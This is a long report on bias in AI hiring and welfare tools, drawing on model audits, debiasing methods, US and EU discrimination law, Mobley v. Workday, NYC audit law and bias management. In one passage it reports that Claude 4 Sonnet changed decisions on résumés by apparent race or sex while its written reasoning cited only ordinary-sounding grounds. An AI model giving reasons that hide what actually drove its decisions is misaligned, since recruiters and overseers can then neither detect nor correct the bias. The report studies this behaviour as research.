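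Small changes to the prompt had unpredictable effects. Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks also deleted phrases about diversity in Meta's description that might have explained the direction of the bias, but the bias remained about as large.

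In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when researchers changed the candidate's apparent race or sex. Its written reasoning never mentioned either trait, and a recruiter who checked it would have found only ordinary-sounding reasons to accept or reject each person.

Karvonen and Marks had more success when they changed the models' internal calculations. Like an embedding, a language model represents text as lists of numbers. The researchers compared the average lists for Black and white people, and for men and women, to find the direction in which each pair differed. They then moved every list to the midpoint along that direction:

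v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

Here v is the original list, u is the direction associated with race or sex, ⟨v, u⟩ is v's position along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If the average position were 1 for white candidates and 3 for Black candidates, the edit would set everyone's position to 2. The researchers made this change throughout the model, for race and sex together.

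The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test and usually below one point. It also worked when names were absent and the model could infer race from an affiliation with a historically Black college. The edit lowered scores on a general knowledge test slightly in three models, by 0.1 to 1.1 points, and by 3.7 points in the fourth.

This method resembles the early debiasing of word embeddings, which left much of the gender information in place. The evidence here is stronger because the researchers measured hiring decisions, not just the geometry they had altered. They compared only Black with white candidates and men with women, so other biases may remain. The method also requires access to a model's internal numbers, so an employer can edit an open model itself but would depend on the developer to edit a closed commercial one.

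The newer models that Vohra and Ravikiran tested might not need such an edit, but the results cannot show whether they do, because the prompts were minimal and left out the company details that exposed the bias in Karvonen and Marks's tests.

### Interviewing people the company knows less about

An employer has little data on outcomes for the kinds of applicants it has rarely interviewed, and correcting a model's scores does not add any. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) proposes giving some preference to applicants whose prospects are uncertain. The researchers tested this on résumés submitted for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 company, where about 10% of interviewed applicants received an offer.

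According to MIT Sloan, the business school, researchers compared three hiring algorithms. The first learned from a fixed set of past decisions, and the second updated its data as new interview results arrived. The third added an exploration bonus to an applicant's estimated quality, and this bonus was larger when the algorithm was less certain about the applicant.

Suppose the company has interviewed 400 people from one group and made offers to 10%, and has interviewed 25 from another and made offers to 8%. A conventional model would prefer the first group. The standard error is about 1.5 percentage points for the first group and 5.4 for the second. If the algorithm adds this as a bonus for uncertainty, the scores become 11.5% and 13.4%, so it interviews more people from the second group. This preference lasts only if the new interviews support it. If the second group's offer rate is still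 8% after 400 interviews, its bonus shrinks to about 1.4 points and the first group moves ahead again.

Li and colleagues found that exploration improved both the quality and the diversity of the applicants selected for interview, a counterexample to the idea that greater diversity must reduce quality. But they evaluated the algorithms on past data, and the company had not interviewed most of the rejected applicants, so part of the result depends on estimates of how those people would have done. They also measured quality by success in the company's own hiring process. If the interviewers were prejudiced, the algorithm would learn from their prejudice, however many new people it sent them.

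### Will recruiters correct a biased recommendation?

Employers often say that a person makes the final decision. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether this protects applicants from a biased model in *No Thoughts Just AI*. They asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations using simulated AI recommendations. The candidates were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men, according to the University of Washington's summary, *People mirror AI systems hiring biases, study finds* (2025).

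Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations or neutral ones. Participants given biased recommendations tended to favour the same group as the AI. *BiasLab* (2026), a separate study of language models in the workplace, reports that participants in the experiment selected the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time.

Participants favored no group when they chose without AI, which suggests that the recommendations caused the bias rather than matching their existing preferences. But the candidates were fictional and equally qualified, so participants had little reason to overrule the AI. Professional recruiters who can search for alternatives and are accountable for the result may behave differently.

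Some evidence that hiring systems repeat past discrimination comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed recruiters' work on 58,765 job openings between April 2023 and July 2025. For each opening, the system recommended 100 candidates, and the recruiter could check the list or skip it and search a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Jobindex hid candidates' names, photographs and gender.

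The researchers divided the share of available women selected by the share of available men selected. A ratio of 1 means equal selection rates, and 0.7 means a woman was 30% less likely than a man to be selected.

| Candidates selected | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|
| Highest-ranked recommendations for jobs where recruiters checked the list | 0.71 |
| Contacted from that list | 0.79 |
| Contacted through later manual searches for the same jobs | 0.88 |
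| All contacted for those jobs | 0.85 |
| All contacted for jobs where recruiters skipped the list | 0.81 |

For jobs where the recruiters checked the system's recommendations, they contacted a more balanced group than they would have by contacting only the highest-ranked candidates. This comparison is fairly strong because both groups are for the same jobs.

Kaya and Bogers also argue that looking at the recommendations helped recruiters make fairer choices in their later searches, but the evidence for this is weaker. Recruiters chose when to check the list, partly according to the industry and the difficulty of the job, so the 0.85 and 0.81 may reflect different kinds of work. One of the two researchers works for Jobindex.

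The ratios compare women and men across all available CVs without considering who was qualified for each job, so they do not show how much discrimination occurred. If most openings were in fields where few women work, even a perfect system could have a ratio below 1. The training label is also a problem because it records whether contacted candidates responded positively to a job, and Jobindex has no such responses from people its recruiters never contacted. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the system may have learned biases from the years when recruiters could still see names and photographs.

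### What is known about systems in use

Jobindex is unusual because outsiders can read a detailed analysis of a system that recruiters use, whereas most screening products are proprietary. In a 2024 review of the field, Wilson and Caliskan found no independent audits of race or gender bias in such products. One audit done with a vendor's cooperation had found no adverse impact, but they considered it hard to generalise from.

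Kline and colleagues' experiment provides some indirect evidence, because they sent applications through companies' real hiring websites. The racial gap varied little between the outside software providers that ran those sites, so the researchers concluded that screening algorithms were unlikely to explain why some companies discriminated more than others. But they began sending applications in 2019, before employers could use today's language models. The comparison also could not detect a bias that all the providers shared.

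Laboratory audits alone cannot fill this gap. A commercial product may combine a language model with the vendor's instructions, filters for required qualifications, a cutoff and a recruiter's judgement, and any of these can change who gets an interview. Gao and colleagues note that Workday, a large supplier of hiring software, faces a US class action over alleged discrimination, but their audit tested general-purpose models, not Workday's product. Repeating Kline and colleagues' experiment at companies that now screen with language models would test the whole process, including the people who act on the results.

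## How much bias in hiring does the law allow?

US employment law sets no permitted amount of bias. Employers may not treat someone even slightly worse because of a protected characteristic (disparate treatment). They also may not use neutral-looking practices that disadvantage a protected group without sufficient justification (disparate impact). Under the second rule, a practice the employer can justify can be lawful even if it produces a larger gap between groups than an unjustified, unlawful one. Most claims about hiring software rely on disparate impact, because a model trained on old records can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it.

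The main statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Separate laws cover age and disability.

### The three-step test

The Supreme Court introduced disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well, and both excluded more Black workers than white ones. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that good intentions did not save the requirements. In 1989 the Court made such cases harder to win, and in 1991 Congress partly reversed that decision and wrote a test into Title VII. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that attacks the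 way federal agencies have applied this test, sets out its three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparity between groups.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity.

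The law firm Parsons Behle, in *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026), gives the example of a rule that employees must be able to lift 100 pounds. The rule would exclude more women than men, so the employer needs to show that the job requires that much lifting strength.

The club-membership model from the earlier hiring example would probably fail the test. With a cutoff of 0.8, it selects 450 of 1,000 men and 50 of 1,000 women, which is a clear disparity. The company could answer that its managers had hired 480 of the 500 people the model picks, but that shows only that the model imitates the managers. Even if a court accepted this answer, the women could propose deleting club membership from the data, which would give all qualified applicants the same score. The company could then fill 500 vacancies by drawing lots among those applicants.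 Everyone it hired would still be qualified, and about half would be women.

Employers usually defend a hiring test by showing that its scores match later job performance, which is often measured by supervisors' ratings. If supervisors underrate women, a model that also underrates them will look job-related. Biased labels can therefore both cause a disparity in hiring and help the employer defend it.

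### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, and three other agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under a rule of thumb in the guidelines, the agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of disparate impact if it is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate.

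The managers in the hiring example selected 50% of men and 30% of women, so the ratio is

30% ÷ 50% = 0.6

This ratio is well below 0.8. To reach 0.8, the managers would have had to hire 400 of the 1,000 women instead of 300. But they would still have rejected 100 qualified women because of their sex, and each of those women could sue for disparate treatment. Meeting the rule makes an investigation less likely but does not give an employer immunity.

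The Guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. A smaller gap can count as disparate impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it rests on very few people. The following examples show why:

| Applicants in each group | Men hired | Women hired | Ratio | Could chance explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 (50%) | 3 (30%) | 0.60 | Easily: a gap this large would arise about 65% of the time |
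| 1,000 | 500 (50%) | 300 (30%) | 0.60 | No: the gap is about nine standard errors |
| 10,000 | 5,000 (50%) | 4,700 (47%) | 0.94 | Hardly: less than 1 time in 10,000 |

The first employer fails the rule on very weak evidence, while the third passes despite a gap that needs an explanation. The same thing would happen with the real employers in Kline and colleagues' experiment. They contacted 25% of applicants with white names and 23% of those with Black names, a ratio of 0.92, so as a group they would pass.

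The rule also works poorly when employers reject few people. If a screening program rejects 2% of men and 4% of women, the selection rates are 98% and 96%, and the ratio is 0.98, even though women are twice as likely as men to be rejected.

### Less discriminatory algorithms

The third step of the test may matter more for software than for older selection methods, because a developer can easily produce many versions of a model. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023), Black, Koepke and colleagues point out that many models can usually predict an outcome about equally well, but can affect groups differently. They argue that the law should require companies to make a reasonable search for the less discriminatory ones before using a model.

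Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for jobs, and half of each group is qualified. Two models each reject 100 qualified people and make no other mistakes, so both are 90% accurate.

| | Qualified men rejected | Qualified women rejected | Men selected | Women selected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 80 | 230 (46%) | 170 (34%) | 0.74 |
| Model B | 50 | 50 | 200 (40%) | 200 (40%) | 1.00 |

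An employer that compared only accuracy could choose model A without knowing that model B existed. It would lose nothing by choosing B, since both models select 400 qualified people.

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas examine how far such a search can go in *Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024). One limit is mathematical, because accuracy and the groups' base rates together restrict how small the disparity can be. A group's selection rate can differ from its base rate by no more than the model's error rate for that group. For two groups of equal size, it follows that

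gap in selection rates ≥ gap in base rates − 2 × overall error rate

If the base rates in two groups are 50% and 30%, a model with 95% accuracy must leave a gap of at least 10 points between their selection rates, while a model with 90% accuracy could in principle leave none.

This limit assumes that the labels are right. If the labels record prejudiced hiring decisions, a court that used them to judge whether a model is "equally effective" would reject fairer models for disagreeing with those decisions.

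Laufer and colleagues also prove that finding the least discriminatory model of a given quality can be computationally intractable. They warn that a model which looks fairer on past applicants may not be fairer to new ones. An alternative that meets the employer's needs can also leave members of the disadvantaged group worse off. But they found that simple searches using little computation often turn up good alternatives. Their results are therefore a reason not to demand the least discriminatory model possible, but they don't justify failing to search for a better one.

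The larger obstacle is that Title VII requires the applicant to prove that a better alternative exists, while the employer or its vendor holds the data and the model. Black and colleagues therefore want companies to search for alternatives themselves.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

The best-known test of these rules for AI is a lawsuit against Workday, whose software many employers use to receive and sort applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours. His résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and the plaintiffs say this could have acted as a proxy for his race (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026).

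The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) describes two Workday tools. The complaint describes a form of historical bias. It alleges that one tool detects when an employer disfavours members of a protected group and then recommends fewer of them, and that the algorithms learn only from a company's existing employees. Workday says this tool only connects employers to other companies' AI features. The second tool, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from a job posting and an application, and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday says employers can switch it off or ignore it.

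Workday's first defence was that it does not hire anyone. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims continue, accepting that a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent. She reasoned that an employer cannot escape liability by handing a traditional function such as hiring to a third party, according to the law firm Duane Morris's *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit*. On the facts Mobley alleged, Workday's software took part in hiring decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. If vendors could not be liable, one could sell the same biased model to thousands of employers and leave applicants to sue each employer separately.

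In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 and over that they could join his age claim. Workday said there could be hundreds of millions of them. Lin answered that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to keep people uninformed. The central question, whether the system has a disparate impact by age, was the same for everyone in the group. At this stage the plaintiffs needed little more than a plausible claim, and the ruling's only effect was to allow the notice.

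In March 2026, Lin held that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, the trade publication HR Dive reports. In July she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling before the case ends, according to Law360's case timeline, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. According to the same timeline, the court ruled on 1 June that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, so the plaintiffs must prove a disparity without seeing the company's own tests for one.

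On 22 June Lin allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from its headquarters in California. Under that law, a vendor is directly liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customers are liable, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Lin also let one plaintiff pursue a claim of disability bias by proxy, arguing that hiring algorithms can infer illness from gaps for medical leave or treatment. She dismissed another plaintiff's new claim of bias against Asian Americans, because the plaintiff had not asked permission to add it.

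The plaintiffs asked in September to sue as a class over race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the court to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of these people, that the features differ and each customer configures them, and that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation. The data the plaintiffs obtained do not include applicants' ages. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet found that Workday's tools are biased.

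The public evidence cannot settle the question either. According to the plaintiffs, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. At that rate, an applicant would have about a 1 in 2,700 chance of getting no offers from 100 applications. If each application had only a 2% chance of success, the probability would be 13%. Among millions of applicants, many will have a record like Mobley's without any discrimination.

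One of Workday's arguments has a similar weakness. Workday says the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. But people seldom join such a lawsuit unless employers have rejected them, so the plaintiffs would report similar experiences with both groups of employers even if the features were biased. A useful comparison would measure selection rates by age among all applicants to each group.

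### The federal turn against disparate impact

The EEOC supported Mobley early in the case but has since reversed its general position on disparate impact. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). The EEOC also deleted its guidance on testing hiring algorithms for disparate impact.

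In February 2026 the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department whether the agency's approach was constitutional. The department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, answered on 9 June that it was not. It argued that the Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race or to push others into doing so. Almost every hiring practice affects some groups more than others. If an employer can be liable for such effects alone, and can defend itself only with an expensive study, its safest course is to equalize results between groups by taking race into account. The office concluded that the government would then be causing the discrimination that the Constitution prohibits.

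The opinion's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam on which white candidates did better than others, then threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court ruled that discarding the results was itself discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would lose such a suit.

From this, the Office of Legal Counsel concludes that disparate impact is lawful only as a way of exposing practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination. It would tighten all three steps:

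| Step | Requirement in the opinion |
|---|---|
| Disparity | The applicant must prove that the specific practice caused it, from the first filing onwards |
| Business necessity | The employer need only show that the practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose |
| Alternative | The applicant must prove that it works equally well, including on cost; a debatable case is not enough |

These changes would greatly affect cases about historical bias, which often involve no intent to discriminate. A company that trains a model on its past hires may sincerely want the best candidates. Under the opinion, a plausible link between the score and the job would usually protect the company, even if the model had learned the prejudices of managers who left years ago. The applicant's main remaining way to win would be to produce a better model.

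Defenders of disparate impact reply that the doctrine targets unnecessary barriers and does not require equal results. An employer with a racial gap in hiring can keep a practice that is necessary for the job, and replace one that is not, without considering anyone's race. Title VII also states that it does not require preferential treatment to correct a workforce imbalance. *Griggs* poses a problem for the opinion because the Supreme Court ruled against the company even though lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The Office of Legal Counsel responds that those findings were controversial and that the risk of intentional discrimination was serious.

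*Ricci* shows that the pressure on employers can be real, but a case about one fire department does not show how often they give in to it. Racial balancing does not seem to be the norm when employers first contact applicants, since the large companies in Kline and colleagues' experiment favoured white names on average. The opinion's claim that the doctrine must protect everyone equally is stronger. Many of the language models tested since 2024 favoured women or Black applicants, and men or white applicants could use the same three steps against an employer that relied on such a model.

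Since the opinion, the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the 1978 Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. In October it also voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records, as Colvin (2026) reports in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*. Unequal policing can affect hiring through these records.

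The agency also moved to end a 1966 requirement that larger employers report the race and sex of their workers each year. Lucas argued that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate in order to diversify, while the only Democratic commissioner, Kalpana Kotagal, said that ending them would cripple the agency's ability to protect workers (Olson and Savage, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*, 2026). The final vote, on 8 December 2026, was 2–1 (NPR, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*, 2026). The reports helped the EEOC decide where to investigate, but they could never prove that a screening model was biased because they cover employees and not applicants.

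### What private suits and state laws still allow

The opinion binds only the EEOC, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green notes in *The Death of Disparate Impact*. It does not amend Title VII, and applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims themselves under federal or state law, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Withdrawing the Guidelines would not change this, because the three steps are in the statute. Former agency leaders have called the opinion a risk to employers, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). An employer that stopped testing its software because of the opinion could still lose in court.

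The opinion also does not cover age discrimination, because the Constitution treats age differently from race. It therefore does not affect the age claim that 15,000 people have joined against Workday. But federal law has always given employers an easier defence in age cases. They need only show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

States can go further than federal law. California's statute applies directly to vendors, as the June ruling against Workday shows. Since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). New York City and Colorado have adopted rules specifically for automated decisions.

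Private enforcement is weak in practice, however, because a rejected applicant rarely knows that a model scored them, and one person's rejections prove little. Without a federal agency to investigate, most of the work is left to lawyers who can afford years of litigation over data that the other side holds. At the end of 2026, nearly four years after Mobley sued, the court had not reached the question of whether the tools are biased.

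### When a correction is itself discrimination

An employer that finds a disparity cannot always use the most direct method to remove it. The 1991 Act forbids employers to adjust employment test scores or use different cutoffs on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If a hiring model counts as an employment test, the Act rules out several of the corrections described earlier, even those that would make decisions more accurate.

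| Correction | How it uses the protected characteristic | Likely position in US hiring |
|---|---|---|
| A cutoff of 0.8 for men and 0.5 for women | To decide each applicant's case | Prohibited |
| Dividing women's scores by 0.6 | To decide each applicant's case | Prohibited |
| Reweighing past records | In training only | Unsettled |
| Choosing the fairer of two equally accurate models | To compare models before use | Easier to defend, but disputed |
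| Deleting a feature unrelated to the job | At most to find the feature | Easier to defend |
| Predicting job performance instead of past hiring | Not at all | Safest |

The timing of a correction for bias matters. In *Ricci*, New Haven discarded the results of a fire department promotion test after it knew who had passed, so identifiable people lost promotions. The Supreme Court said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. Comparing models before scoring any real applicant fits that description well, while discarding a model's shortlist because it contains too many men looks much more like what New Haven did.

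The Office of Legal Counsel takes a stricter view, arguing that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that reading, if an employer chose model B over model A because B selects more women or more Black applicants, someone whom only model A would have picked could sue. The employer would have a stronger defense if it could show that model A misjudged the people it rejected.

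Past hiring records alone usually can't show this, for the reasons given earlier. An employer that gathers independent evidence of who can do the work, such as trial tasks graded without the candidates' names, therefore builds a better model and has a stronger legal position.

### Indirect discrimination in the EU

EU law draws a similar line between direct and indirect discrimination. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The claimant does not have to prove intent, and EU legislation sets no numerical threshold like the four-fifths rule. Separately, the EU's AI Act places duties on the makers and users of hiring systems.

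A hiring method is not "necessary" if a less discriminatory one would serve the employer's aim as well. Once the claimant has established a presumption of discrimination, the employer must justify its choice of method. In the US, by contrast, the applicant must prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

Secrecy also carries more risk for European employers. In *Danfoss* (1989), women earned less on average under a pay system too opaque for them to tell why, and the EU's Court of Justice held that the employer had to prove the system did not discriminate. In *Meister* (2012), the court ruled that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whom the employer hired, but that an employer's refusal to disclose any information can count towards a presumption of discrimination. A claimant could cite both rulings against an employer that uses a secret scoring model.

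EU law also restricts correcting by group, although governments and employers may take positive action for disadvantaged groups. In 1995 the Court of Justice rejected a German rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men where women were under-represented. Two years later it accepted a similar rule that allowed exceptions based on an individual man's circumstances. Adding a fixed bonus to every woman's score would resemble the rule the court rejected.

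## What does managing residual bias involve, and does it work?

Managing residual bias means deciding in advance how much unfair difference and harm to tolerate from a system, checking that it stays within those limits, and changing or stopping it if it does not. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took this approach in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), which states that it is "not possible to achieve zero risk of bias" in an AI system.

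They don't prove this, but their three categories of bias help to explain it. Systemic bias, which they also call historical bias, comes from institutions whose rules and habits favour some groups, even if nobody intends it. Statistical bias comes from unrepresentative data and modelling errors. Human bias comes from systematic errors in people's thinking, such as trusting a score because a computer produced it. Debiasing changes data, models or outputs, but not an employer's promotion rules or the habits of the recruiter who reads the results.

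NIST intended to follow this document with formal guidance. But its web page on the subject, *AI Research* (2020), calls the 2022 publication a first step and, as of its last update in February 2025, lists nothing later. NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) includes fairness "with their harmful biases managed" among the characteristics of trustworthy systems. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. On 9 December NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment, with "super intelligence" replacing "AI" in the title.

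### The management cycle

A welfare office considering a model to choose which claims to investigate should first decide whether it needs one. Schwartz and colleagues warn that organisations tend to assume a technical solution will work, and recommend writing down the system's expected value and consulting the people it will affect before building anything. If most errors come from one confusing question on the form, for example, rewriting the question may do more good than a model.

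The office then lists which groups the model could harm and how. Amsterdam never tested Smart Check for bias against parents, so it missed a gap that its own correction had widened. Group averages can also miss harm to individuals. Under US disability law, a video interview that gives someone a low score because of a speech impairment may be unlawful even if disabled applicants do well on average.

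Next, the office chooses its measures and applies them to the caseworkers the model would replace. Suppose it tests both on the same claims and finds these false positive shares:

| | Caseworkers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 6% |
| Group B | 12% | 9% |
| Gap | 2 points | 3 points |

The model wrongly flags fewer people in both groups than the caseworkers do, but the gap between the groups is wider. If the office limited only the gap, to two points, it would keep the caseworkers and investigate more innocent people in each group. If it limited only the total number of wrong flags, it could accept a model that wrongly flagged almost nobody outside one group. It therefore needs both kinds of limit, and it should set them before it sees the results so that nobody can choose a limit because the model happens to meet it.

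After launch, the office has to monitor the model, which is hard because chance alone can produce a gap between groups. Suppose the office scores 200 people from each of two groups every month and acts if the model's false positive shares for the groups differ by more than five points. Even if the true share is 10% in both groups, the observed gap will exceed five points in roughly one month in ten, or about once a year.

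Pooling six months of data would make such false alarms very rare. But if the model were really flagging 18% of one group wrongly and 10% of the other, it would wrongly flag 96 extra people before the office checked. A monthly check would have about an 80% chance of catching that gap in the first month. The office could reasonably compromise by reviewing the model after one month above the limit and suspending it after two in a row. A fair model would exceed the limit in both months of any given consecutive pair only about 1% of the time.

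Claimants also need a way to challenge a result. US lenders, for instance, must give reasons when they refuse someone credit. Appeals can show a developer where a model goes wrong, but they are a poor measure of bias between groups, because some people are more willing or able to appeal than others.

Finally, someone must have the authority to switch the model off. Schwartz and colleagues recommend making a specific person or team responsible, as large US lenders often do by appointing a chief model risk officer. They also warn against assessing a system's impact only once, at the start, and against giving the team under assessment too much influence over the result.

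### Can people catch a model's mistakes?

Many organisations rely on a person who can overrule the model. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for such oversight. He concluded from earlier research that people are mostly unable to provide it. He also argued that the policies can make a faulty system seem acceptable and shift the blame for its errors onto frontline staff.

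In *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019), one of the experiments behind this view, online participants estimated defendants' risk with the help of a score. They were less accurate than the score alone and could not judge their own accuracy or the score's. Seeing the score also tended to raise their estimates for black defendants and lower them for white ones. The participants were not judges, but the result is consistent with the hiring experiment described earlier, in which people followed biased recommendations.

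Schwartz and colleagues suggest some reasons why experts may do no better. An expert may treat a score as more objective than their own judgement, or use it as cover for their own bias. Experts in medicine or hiring also rarely have training in supervising a model they did not help to build.

But there is good evidence that people can reduce a model's racial disparities. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared their decisions with those the county's risk model would have made alone. The model would have produced a 20-percentage-point gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children, while the staff's decisions produced a gap of nine points. The smaller gap does not prove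 that the staff made better decisions, because it could also come from missing children who need help.

These workers had information the model lacked, including what the caller had told them, and they could override the score. Participants in the experiments mostly had only a short profile and a number. Human oversight may therefore work when the reviewer has independent evidence and the authority to use it. Green argues that agencies should have to show that their form of oversight works before relying on it. A welfare office could test its oversight by adding wrong scores to a set of practice cases and counting how many its staff correct.

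### New York City's bias audits

New York City has gone further than most governments in requiring bias checks. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring tools must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that the tool is being used.

The auditor calculates selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, then divides each rate by the rate for the most-selected group. The law sets no minimum for this ratio. The club-membership model from the earlier hiring example selects 45% of men and 5% of women, a ratio of 0.11. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the model without breaking the audit law, although doing so would risk a discrimination claim. The audit does not cover age or disability,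 or account for who was qualified.

Few employers have published anything. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace or outweigh human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualify. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether an employer without a report is ignoring the law, uses no such tool, or has concluded that the law does not apply. An employer with bad audit results also has a reason to conclude that the law does not apply.

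The city has done little to find out. In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the New York State Comptroller's office reports that the responsible city agency received only two complaints in the law's first two years. The agency reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline to report problems with hiring tools, 75% of the calls went to the wrong place.

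Too few audits have been published to measure whether the law has reduced bias in hiring. Its weak results are better evidence about its scope and enforcement than about audits in general.

Audits have worked well elsewhere. In 2018 researchers published the error rates of three companies' software for identifying the sex of people in photographs. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reports that all three companies then released new versions, which had error rates for darker-skinned women 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points lower. Two companies that the first audit had not covered still had error rates of 31% and 23% for this group. The comparison suggests that public criticism of specific products helped reduce their errors. But the researchers knew the correct answer for every photograph, and the developers could improve their software with better data. A hiring audit that relies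 on biased labels lacks correct answers to check against.

### The EU's duties on high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act bans a few uses of AI, such as predicting whether someone will commit a crime solely from a profile of them, but mostly relies on risk management. It classes systems for recruitment and for deciding who receives public benefits as high-risk. Most duties fall on the provider, which develops or sells the system, and some on the deployer, which uses it.

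Article 9, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to identify risks, eliminate or reduce them through design "in as far as technically feasible", and then control those they cannot eliminate. The residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be "judged to be acceptable". If it is not, the provider has to reduce the risk further or give up the system.

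The Act does not define "acceptable" with a number, and providers of hiring systems can generally assess their own compliance without an outside body. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* argues that the Act's safeguards need further official guidance to remain effective as the technology changes. Technical standards could make judgements about what is acceptable more consistent, but they are behind schedule.

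Article 10's duties cover where the data came from, why any personal data was originally collected, and how the provider prepared it (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 10*). Providers must also examine their datasets for bias and take steps to correct it (van Bekkum, 2024, *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*). A developer in Amazon's position would have to consider the effect of having had mostly male applicants in the past.

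To test a hiring model for ethnic bias, however, a developer usually needs to know applicants' ethnicity, and EU data protection law generally forbids processing such information. Health, religion and sexual orientation have the same protection, but sex, age and nationality do not. The original AI Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems. A 2026 amendment moved the rule to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to other AI systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, the processing must be strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias, and the organisation must meet six conditions:

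- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
- It limits re-use of the data and protects it with measures such as replacing names with codes.
- It controls and documents who has access.
- It does not let other parties have the data.
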